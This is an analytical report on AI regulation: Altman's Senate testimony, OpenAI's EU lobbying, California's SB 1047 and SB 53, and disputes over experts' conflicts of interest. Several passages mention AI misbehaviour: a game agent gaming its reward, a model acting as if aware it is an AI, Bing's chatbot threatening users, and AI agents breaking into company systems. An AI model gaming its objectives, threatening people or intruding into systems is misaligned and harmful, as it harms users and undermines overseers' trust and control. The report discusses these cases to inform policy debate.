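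One exchange counts against the suspicion that Altman was using fear to advertise his product. Blumenthal quoted his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have meant the threat to jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus objected that this was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction, although the exchange gave him the opportunity, but he may have wanted to avoid scaring customers.

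### Marcus and Montgomery

Marcus was an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. He had industry experience as a founder of AI companies, one of which Uber bought, but he did not work for a frontier lab. He had criticized mainstream AI for years. He told the senators that in February 2023 he had largely stopped writing about technical questions and turned to policy, because Microsoft had left its chatbot Sydney on the market after it behaved alarmingly.

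Marcus agreed with Altman that an agency was needed, and thought it should have Cabinet rank. But he put far more weight on independent scientists, who he said should examine systems before wide release. As with a new drug, the company would have to show that the benefits outweighed the harms. The agency would continue to monitor products after release and could recall them. Marcus also wanted companies to disclose their training data, because if a model has already seen material like the test questions, a high score is little evidence of how it will handle something new.

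Marcus thought current systems were unreliable and already dangerous with 100 million users, and guessed that AGI might be 50 years away. Altman thought the benefits of current systems far outweighed their risks, and that much more capable systems might not be very far off. Altman's proposed rules would therefore have applied mainly to products that did not exist yet, while Marcus's would have covered products already on sale.

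When Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said it might slow American companies enough for China to overtake them, or burden small firms with rules that only a company like OpenAI could handle. Marcus also feared regulatory capture, with rules that did nothing except keep small competitors out. Marcus had his own interests in the outcome. A formal role for independent scientists would have given people like him more influence, and he asked for public money for AI that can reason about its own behaviour, a departure from the methods he had long criticised. He also told the senators several times that he was not an expert on how to design agencies or international bodies.

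Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said that, sitting next to Altman, he could see that Altman's fears were sincere. This carries some weight coming from a critic, but such impressions are weak evidence. Altman could also have been sincere about the danger and still have favoured the remedy that burdened OpenAI least.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, proposed "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI and, in high-risk cases, publish tests for bias. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so. He told her he couldn't understand how she could say that. Under questioning from Booker, she later accepted that one might be needed.

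IBM sold AI mainly to other businesses, so rules about uses would have put part of the burden on its customers. They would also have spared IBM from needing a licence for its models. Montgomery said that IBM had held this view for years, and there is no reason to doubt that she believed it. Durbin treated IBM and OpenAI as making the same surprising request, although they wanted different laws. A listener learns little from a company's request to be regulated unless the company says which rule it wants and who would have to follow it.

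### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

In Europe, OpenAI had already made an argument much like Montgomery's. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents about the EU's AI Act that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavy duties, including transparency and human oversight, on those it classes as high-risk. Lawmakers were deciding whether a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 should count as high-risk because someone might use it for a dangerous purpose.

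Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried about this. In September the company followed up with a seven-page white paper, in which it argued that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although others could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work, and said that requiring labels on such content would be enough. It also wanted exemptions for modest uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check. Finally, it asked that developers be allowed to make safety updates quickly, without first waiting for officials to assess them, which was easier to defend on safety grounds than its other requests.

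The European Parliament approved its version of the Act on 14 June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony. The text no longer included the amendment. It created a separate category for powerful general models, with a shorter list of duties, and a spokesperson said that OpenAI had supported this. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI did get what it asked for, but so did Microsoft and Google, which had lobbied in the same direction, and the documents do not show how much OpenAI's paper contributed. OpenAI replied that it had commented at the request of European policymakers.

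Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, accused OpenAI of asking politicians for regulation and boasting of its safety measures, but refusing when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. The white paper partly supports his criticism, since OpenAI cited its own precautions as a reason the law should not treat its models as high-risk.

The white paper contradicts the Senate testimony less than it first appears to. OpenAI wrote the paper before releasing ChatGPT, and was describing the models it had at the time. Altman told the Senate he wanted licences for much more powerful future models. Both positions fit an honest belief that today's AI is mostly harmless and tomorrow's may be very dangerous, but they also fit a company's wish to sell its current products without interference.

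Altman's comments in May 2023 are harder to reconcile with the image of a chief executive begging for rules. He told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the AI Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon said that the company had no plans to leave. He was much warmer about the American licence, which was only an idea, than about the AI Act, which was close to becoming law.

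### The 2025 hearing

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. By then Congress had still not created the agency, Donald Trump was president again, and Republicans controlled the Senate. Ted Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee hearing, which was about winning the AI race against China, and opened it by blaming regulation for Europe's weak technology industry. The four witnesses were all executives: Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The panel included no critic in the role Marcus had played in 2023. Sharon Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, found the senators largely friendly and deferential, as most had been in 2023.

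Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to the U.S. Senate transcript. He said that AI companies need computing power, algorithms and data, and that a country that restricts any of these will lose customers to foreign products. Smith and Su agreed.

Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted this with his endorsement of licensing two years before. The contrast is fair, because requiring models to pass tests before release, under an agency that can withhold a licence, is a form of prior approval. Admittedly, Cruz's wording made it hard to give any other answer, and few witnesses would defend a heavy-handed process. But Altman did not say that a lighter one would be acceptable, and he added that he was nervous about standards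 "being set too early". In *Transcript*, Lima-Strong (2025) summarised him as rejecting any duty on developers to vet their systems before release. This overstates his answer, because Cruz had asked only about government approval.

A shorter exchange may be better evidence of how far he had moved. Senator Maria Cantwell asked each witness whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to set standards for AI. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." Technical standards are far milder than the licence he had once proposed, yet he was less keen on government involvement than the other three witnesses. He said later that he would not mind if a government body adopted standards once the industry had worked them out.

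Altman supported some regulation. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that it made sense to regulate according to risk, and he wanted much stronger protection for children than for adults. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no.

### Why his position changed

Altman told Schatz that some policy was good, but that "as I have learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid that it could go too far. This explanation may well be true. He had already named losing ground to China as a danger in 2023, and events since then had given him grounds to take it more seriously. In 2023 he had thought that America's power over chips and a handful of companies would let it set the rules for everyone. In 2025 he told Cruz that American models were the best in the world, but "not a huge amount of time" ahead, which would make each month of delay more damaging.

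However, his beliefs about AI had changed in a way that should have made him want the agency more. He had told Hirono that licensing was for when AI approached AGI, which he said might take a long time. In his written statement for the 2025 hearing, he was confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, so by his earlier reasoning licences would soon be needed. He may still have seen the same danger but lost faith in the government's ability to manage it. He did not tell the senators what he had learned that changed his mind.

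The new administration explains the timing better. Trump had made it a priority to remove barriers to AI, and in January Altman had joined him to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres that needed permits and power. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a post on the blog thezvi, guesses that Altman was simply representing his business and fitting in with the mood. His 2023 testimony had also fitted the mood, since senators of both parties then wanted to make up for their inaction on social media. If this is right, his earlier support for licensing was no better evidence than his later opposition to it.

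Politics cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had opposed a demanding EU law while Joe Biden was president. It also opposed California's safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, before Trump won the election, though a company can oppose a state law and still want a federal one without contradicting itself.

OpenAI's interests explain all these episodes fairly well. In 2022 it resisted obligations on the models it was selling. In 2023 Altman supported a licence for models that nobody had built, and a company risks little by asking for an agency before anyone starts to draft the law. By 2025 he expected OpenAI to build such models within a few years, so the licence would have applied to its next products, and he opposed it.

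A weakness of this explanation is that almost any statement by a chief executive can be made to fit it. If Altman had still supported licensing in 2025, critics would have said he wanted to shut out competitors, as LeCun already had. Some of the 2023 testimony also fits badly. Altman asked Congress to put the pressure on OpenAI and Google and to leave room for smaller rivals, which a company would not want if its main aim was to keep them out. He also volunteered manipulation as a threshold, even though it might have caught GPT-4. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had similar interests in 2025 but gave Cantwell a different answer about NIST.

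Self-interest seems to best explain which rules OpenAI resisted, and the change of government probably explains why Altman put his opposition so strongly in 2025. He may also have sincerely changed his mind, since people often come to believe what suits them, as Bengio said of himself. How much each explanation contributed matters little to a senator, because Altman's opposition to approval in 2025 was predictable from his job and his audience, and so was weak evidence about whether approval would be disastrous. The details of his 2023 proposal, such as the tests and the outside audits, deserved more attention than the fact that a chief executive had made it.

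## California's AI safety bills and the experts on each side, 2024–2025

Congress never created the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023, so the first big American fight over binding safety rules for frontier models took place in California. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophes. The legislature passed it in August by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. Insiders helped write the first bill and campaigned on both sides of it. After the veto, one of its leading critics advised the governor on what to do next.

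### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of such models (versions adjusted with further training) if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million and passed a lower computing threshold. In June, an Assembly committee had described the bill's targets as models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

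Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan with tests for dangerous abilities. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the plan. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

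An outside auditor would have checked each developer every year from 2026, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for later violations. Companies would also have had to let employees tell the state about a dangerous model, even if the company had broken no law.

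A new nine-member board would have approved changes to the computing thresholds. One member would have come from the AI industry and another from the open-source community, but no member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. This arrangement was a sensible way to get industry knowledge without financial conflicts of interest, though it would have excluded most people with current experience of frontier models unless they sold their shares.

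SB 1047 was much weaker than the licensing system Altman had asked for, because developers would not have needed permission to train or release a model. OpenAI still opposed the bill, saying that it would slow innovation and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), that national security risks were a matter for the federal government.

### Supporters and opponents

Scientists with industry experience were on both sides. Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047. LeCun, then at Meta, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and now runs an AI investment fund. Ng told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI, but "unfortunately SB-1047 is not one of them".

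AI companies split as well. Google and Meta joined OpenAI in opposing the bill, while Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with it, supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. Most of the prominent investors who spoke up opposed it.

Opponents argued that the bill would concentrate AI in the hands of a few rich companies. Three of the richest were trying to stop it, so they are unlikely to have designed it for their own benefit. But a rule that large companies dislike can still hurt their small competitors more, so the argument depended on whether small companies would have to comply.

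Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that only the largest start-ups could afford a $100 million training run. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), by contrast, told Wiener that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely spent more than that on training, citing the many that had raised over $100 million from investors. But a company that raises $100 million does not usually spend it all on training one model, so the professors were closer to the truth.

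In their letters, both the professors and Andreessen Horowitz claimed authority from experience. The professors called themselves "some of the experts who understand these systems most", which is a fair description of Hinton and Bengio on neural networks. Their expertise gives less support to their prediction that companies would not leave California. Andreessen Horowitz said it had "keen insight" into AI because it held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms. Those investments were also its reason to oppose the bill, which gave it a conflict of interest.

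But the firm had read the bill carefully. In its letter of 2 August, it objected that the rules covered fine-tuned models even if the fine-tuning cost very little, that company officers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, and that competitors could get confidential safety documents through public-records requests. By the end of the month, legislators had added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, removed the threat of perjury and exempted the documents from such requests. Wiener presented the fine-tuning minimum as a response to open-source developers, so the firm was probably not the only cause of these changes.

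Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the amended bill. In December its partner Martin Casado called SB 1047 the worst of the AI bills then in circulation. The firm's deeper objection was to regulating developers at all, rather than products once they reach consumers, and no amendment could have resolved it. The perjury clause also gave rise to a rumour that the bill would send start-up founders to jail, a claim that Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, attributes to some venture capital firms. Even under the earlier draft, only someone who knowingly made a false statement could have been jailed.

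The professors predicted in their letter that rejecting the bill would look like a worse mistake within a year, when more capable models came out. By July 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI had added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This supports the professors' view of how fast the risks would grow, but it doesn't show that SB 1047 was the right response, since the companies added those safeguards without it.

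### The lab employees' letter

On 9 September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of frontier labs urged Newsom to sign the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their statement that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signatories included Hinton, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI.

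Thirty-seven of the 113 signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* lists 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. These 37 had the most to lose, and their signatures are the strongest evidence in the letter. The signatories from Anthropic risked less because their employer had already come to support the bill.

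The letter was most credible on whether testing was feasible, because people who build and test models know this from their work, and their employers had an incentive to exaggerate the burden. The signatories' belief that severe risks might arrive soon was more speculative. They also did not speak for their colleagues in general. Google DeepMind had roughly 2,600 employees at the time, and fewer than one in a hundred of them signed, though fear of the consequences may have deterred some others.

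In July 2026 more than 1,200 lab employees signed another statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). About ten times as many people signed as in 2024, but employees risked much less by signing alongside their bosses. They were also requesting tools for possible later use, whereas the 2024 letter backed a law that would soon have imposed duties and penalties on its signatories' employers.

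Employees had already influenced the bill less visibly. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, wrote in an open letter that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis with three paragraphs from the letter and presented the bill as a way to strengthen the companies' weak obligations to share what they knew about risks.

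### Li, Hendrycks and their disputed interests

Fei-Fei Li created ImageNet, a database of labelled pictures that researchers used to train and test image-recognition systems, and journalists call her the "godmother of AI". In an August 2024 opinion article in Fortune, she argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse of their models. She also predicted that its "kill switch" requirement would devastate open-source development, because programmers would fear that the models they had downloaded might be deleted. She expected this to cripple academic research.

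The kill-switch argument was largely mistaken. The Assembly committee had explained in June that developers would need to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, and that downloaded copies would contain no such switch. Li's error was partly understandable, because the committee's summary of the bill applied the condition of developer control to modified copies of a model but not to the model itself. Legislators later applied it to both. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus also disputed her account of what developers would be liable for.

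Li admitted that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but feared they would cross it if universities ever got enough money. She called for more public investment in AI but did not mention that SB 1047 included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for academic researchers.

The article also did not mention that Li was running an AI start-up, World Labs. Andreessen Horowitz was one of the lead investors in its first $230 million of funding, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*, and Casado was an early backer. The Verge had named the firm as an investor in July, in *The 'godmother of AI' has a new startup already worth $1 billion*, but many readers of her article would not have known. CalChamber, the state's Chamber of Commerce, promoted the article in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, which described her as a professor and co-director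 of a Stanford institute.

Li's standing helped the bill's opponents. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, joined them. Fortune (2024) reported that they sided with Li, and it also introduced her only as a Stanford computer scientist and former Google researcher.

World Labs probably had little direct stake in the bill, because the rules would have applied to it only if it spent more than two-fifths of its $230 million on training a single model. Li's relationship with an investor that was campaigning against the bill matters more, though she may well have held the same view without it. Her concern for open models and university research fits her academic career at least as well as it fits her company. She should have disclosed her tie to the investor so that readers could decide how much it mattered.

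Opponents of the bill made a similar charge against Dan Hendrycks. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's three sponsors and helped draft it. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for safety. Three days after Gray Swan's public launch in July 2024, Friedman pointed out in Pirate Wires (2024) that its products looked suited to the audits the bill would require. Friedman added that the center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with the effective altruism movement.

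Gray Swan replied that it was not a compliance auditor and never would be. Hendrycks still gave up his entire stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. Legislators later moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026, which would have made the conflict more serious if he had kept his shares.

Hendrycks kept supporting the bill after it could no longer make him money through Gray Swan, so his stake in the company is a poor explanation for his support. He still had other interests, since his organisation depends on donors who take the risk of extinction seriously and he was an adviser to Musk's xAI. Li could not have removed her conflict in the same way without leaving the company she led, but she could easily have disclosed it in one sentence.

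### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. The bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, he argued, but miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules that considered whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that were based on evidence of how AI's capabilities were developing.

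The threshold was a weakness because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The bill dealt with part of the problem by having a state agency update the computing threshold every year from 2027. Newsom's alternative was rules for high-risk uses, much like those IBM had proposed to the Senate. Such rules work for a hospital or a bank, but they do little to stop somebody from using a general model to design a weapon, because that person will ignore them and only the developer is in a position to prevent it.

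Li had also called the threshold arbitrary, but Newsom's veto message does not include her arguments about liability, kill switches and open-source software. She and Andreessen Horowitz had worried that the rules would reach too many small developers, while Newsom complained that they left small models out. He also rejected the view that California should leave national security risks to the federal government, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. If the message reflects his real reasons, the bill's opponents persuaded him of only part of their case. But he was under heavy pressure from his own party and the technology industry, and a governor would not admit in a veto message to giving in to such pressure.

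When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he was working with Li and other experts on new guardrails. Li co-led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley who had spent more than 20 years at Microsoft. Li had been among the bill's best-known opponents, and neither of the other two had been a leading supporter.

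### Whether to wait for evidence

Li also made a more general case for caution in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article she wrote with sixteen others. They argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that "highly committal" measures need strong evidence of the risks they address. In particular, they wanted research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond existing technology. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only information available in a library book, a law aimed at the chatbot prevents little harm. They also proposed a blueprint setting out in advance which policies suited which conditions, so that governments could act as the evidence came in.

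Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author, thought politicians were moving too fast. She told Fortune (2024) that there was "a madness about AI regulation", with about 120 proposals in Congress over the past year and 600 more in the states. Casado, who appeared beside her, hoped academics and technologists would do more to inform policymakers. He said that an investor like him should have a voice in the conversation but not drive it, and that he had been driving it over SB 1047.

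In the strongest reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pointed out that five of the article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they did not name the people or the organizations. Casper and colleagues called this a failure to meet ethical standards for research, and argued that a policymaker who knew about the ties might have read the article very differently.

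They were right about disclosure. But the other twelve authors signed the same article, and the ties do not make its argument wrong, so Casper and colleagues also had to answer the argument itself. They pointed out that much of the evidence about AI belongs to companies that can choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. A government that waits for proof will therefore tend to neglect the risks that companies do not report and those that have not happened yet.

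Casper and colleagues also compared recent calls for more evidence with a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony urging Congress to be cautious about regulating tobacco, and the wording is very similar. The comparison shows that an industry can use such language to delay rules. It is weaker evidence that this is happening with AI, because people also ask for more evidence when there really is too little.

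Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems (like banning a food ingredient), from process regulation, which limits how they go about it (like requiring nutrition labels). They accepted that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they thought it was a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because requiring developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents produces the missing evidence. They listed 15 such measures and found that in February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI safety institute. Some of the 15 would create work for academic researchers like themselves, although that is a much smaller interest than a stake in a company.

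By this standard, SB 1047 combined process rules, which required safety plans, audits and incident reports, with a substantive ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The two sides also disagreed less than their tone suggested. The advocates of evidence-based policy wanted strong proof only for highly committal policies, and they too favoured reporting incidents and monitoring models, although they did not say what part regulators should play.

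### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom's expert group published its final report in June 2025. The group took no position on any particular bill, but it recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outside experts evaluate models. It advised against relying on computing power alone to decide whom to regulate. It also drew on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies had withheld what they knew about the dangers. The group found that the evidence of severe risks from AI had grown since its March draft.

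Li had co-led a report that supported several aims of the bill she had helped to defeat. Someone who knew only about her investors would not have predicted this, so her support is better evidence of her views than her earlier opposition. However, it required little sacrifice, because duties that fell only on the largest developers would not have affected World Labs.

Cuéllar's move to Anthropic a year after the report raised another question about conflicts of interest. He became the company's head of global affairs in August 2026, according to the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026). Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which followed the report he co-led. His new job is not evidence that he shaped his advice to suit a future employer, since many people with no tie to Anthropic wanted the same things and two other people led the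 group with him. Even SB 1047's strict rule for board members would not have covered such a tie in 2025, because it applied only to interests they held when appointed or during their term.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 early in 2025 with two parts of the vetoed bill, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. He added disclosure requirements after the expert report came out. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

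| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must publish, with redactions | Must publish, with redactions |
| Model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | No release | No general ban |
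| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required, but developers must say how far outside evaluators took part |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees in general | Mainly protects employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

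Some of SB 53 came fairly directly from the experts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tied several amendments to the group's report. One required developers to define capability thresholds, the ability levels at which a model becomes dangerous, and disclose when a model crossed them. Labs including Anthropic and OpenAI already used such thresholds in their own safety policies, so the law made this industry practice mandatory. Lab employees deserve some of the credit for the whistleblower protections, which they had publicly demanded. People who had never worked under a lab's confidentiality agreements might have thought these protections less urgent.

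Other parts of SB 53 look more like bargaining. The committee wanted to spare small start-ups and proposed exempting developers with revenue below $100 million, a threshold the final law raised to $500 million. Any such threshold is a judgement about who can afford to comply, and technical knowledge could not have shown that the higher one was correct. Outside audits are a clearer example. The expert group had argued for outside evaluation, and an earlier draft of the bill required audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement before the final vote, moving the law away from the experts' advice and towards what developers preferred.

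Expertise and bargaining could both explain why SB 53 has no ban on releasing dangerous models. Nobody has a reliable way to measure whether the risk of a catastrophe is "unreasonable", which is a serious argument for starting with disclosure. The ban was also the part of SB 1047 that could have cost companies the most, and Wiener needed a bill that the same governor would sign. Newsom's own experts had recommended much of what was in SB 53, which helped. When the bill passed, Bruce Reed of the advocacy group Common Sense Media credited both Wiener and the governor's working group in a California State Senate press release.

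New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier safety laws, despite the White House's opposition to state regulation. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the sponsors of all three states' laws called on the labs to agree on a way to pace AI development, with outsiders checking compliance. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot". Wiener could only ask the labs to do this, because SB 53 gives California no general power to stop a developer from releasing a model the state considers too dangerous.

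## Anthropic's founders and the charge that their warnings serve the company

Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53. Two weeks after Newsom signed it, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused the company of frightening people to get regulation that suited it. LeCun had made much the same charge two years earlier. Anthropic is a good test of the charge because its founders have warned about AI for years and have grown very rich building it.

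### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei said in a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that OpenAI's leaders had not taken the risks seriously. Huamani (2026) noted that Anthropic has pitched itself as more responsible than its rivals since its founding.

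The founders assume that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever they do, so it matters who gets there first. They think a careful company has the best chance of making the technology safe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote a post, quoted in Fortune (2026), that described this as the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, that building it too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic has therefore looked for a middle way.

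The argument is coherent, but any lab that thinks well of itself can use it. It also makes Anthropic's motives hard to judge, because to stay in front the company needs the best models, a lot of revenue and vast computing power, all of which a company with no interest in safety would also want.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, grants that Kaplan's logic was sound and finds this the most worrying part. The worry is fair, because competition made the promise to pause valuable.

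The journalist Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark, another co-founder, why private companies should build AI if, as Anthropic has suggested, it is like a nuclear weapon. Clark answered that AI is more like a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons at the same time, and that society has to decide how to govern such factories. That is a reason not to ban AI, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should be one of the companies building it.

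### Clark's essay and the quarrel it started

Clark was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI. In his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, published in October 2025, he recalled being afraid of shapes in his bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

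As evidence, Clark said that Anthropic's latest model, Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs than earlier ones of acting as if it knew it was an AI, and that AI tools had begun to write parts of the software used to train their successors. He also recalled a boat-racing game from 2016, when he and Amodei were at OpenAI, in which an AI agent learned to ignore the finishing line and set its boat on fire repeatedly because that scored more points. He thought language models posed the same problem, since developers train them towards a goal that only roughly matches what people want.

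Clark's policy proposals were mild. He wanted labs to listen to the public, and told his audience to "force us" to share data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. In arguing that disclosure rules should be in place before a public crisis came, he said that a crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". A suspicious reader could take this remark as a plan to exploit fear.

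Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He did not discuss the boat or the model tests. According to the sympathetic Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he had been more careful on a podcast that May, when he said that job losses and loss of control were legitimate worries but that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence.

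Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in it. He also praised Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, where he was a director, and criticised unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". Sacks called him a funder of "dirty tricks" against President Trump, and Musk, whose lab xAI was not among those Hoffman praised, endorsed Sacks. Nolan (2025) recounts the exchange in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sacks was also a venture capitalist with AI investments, so every participant had something to gain or lose. Hoffman deserves credit for disclosing his firm's investment, but his praise is weak evidence because an investor would probably have praised Anthropic whether or not it deserved it.

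Amodei answered Sacks's post a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with revenue under $500 million. He said that harming start-ups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also stressed how much he agreed with the administration, which is unsurprising given that Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Department of War.

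### What would count as capture

Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, lobbying counts as capture only if it succeeds and the resulting rule is bad, so a company that profits from a good rule it lobbied for has not captured anybody. Sacks was therefore accusing Anthropic of attempting capture, unless he could show that the laws it supported were harmful.

To learn how AI companies influence American policy, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee looked at a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most.

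Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss and how, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Ten experts mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

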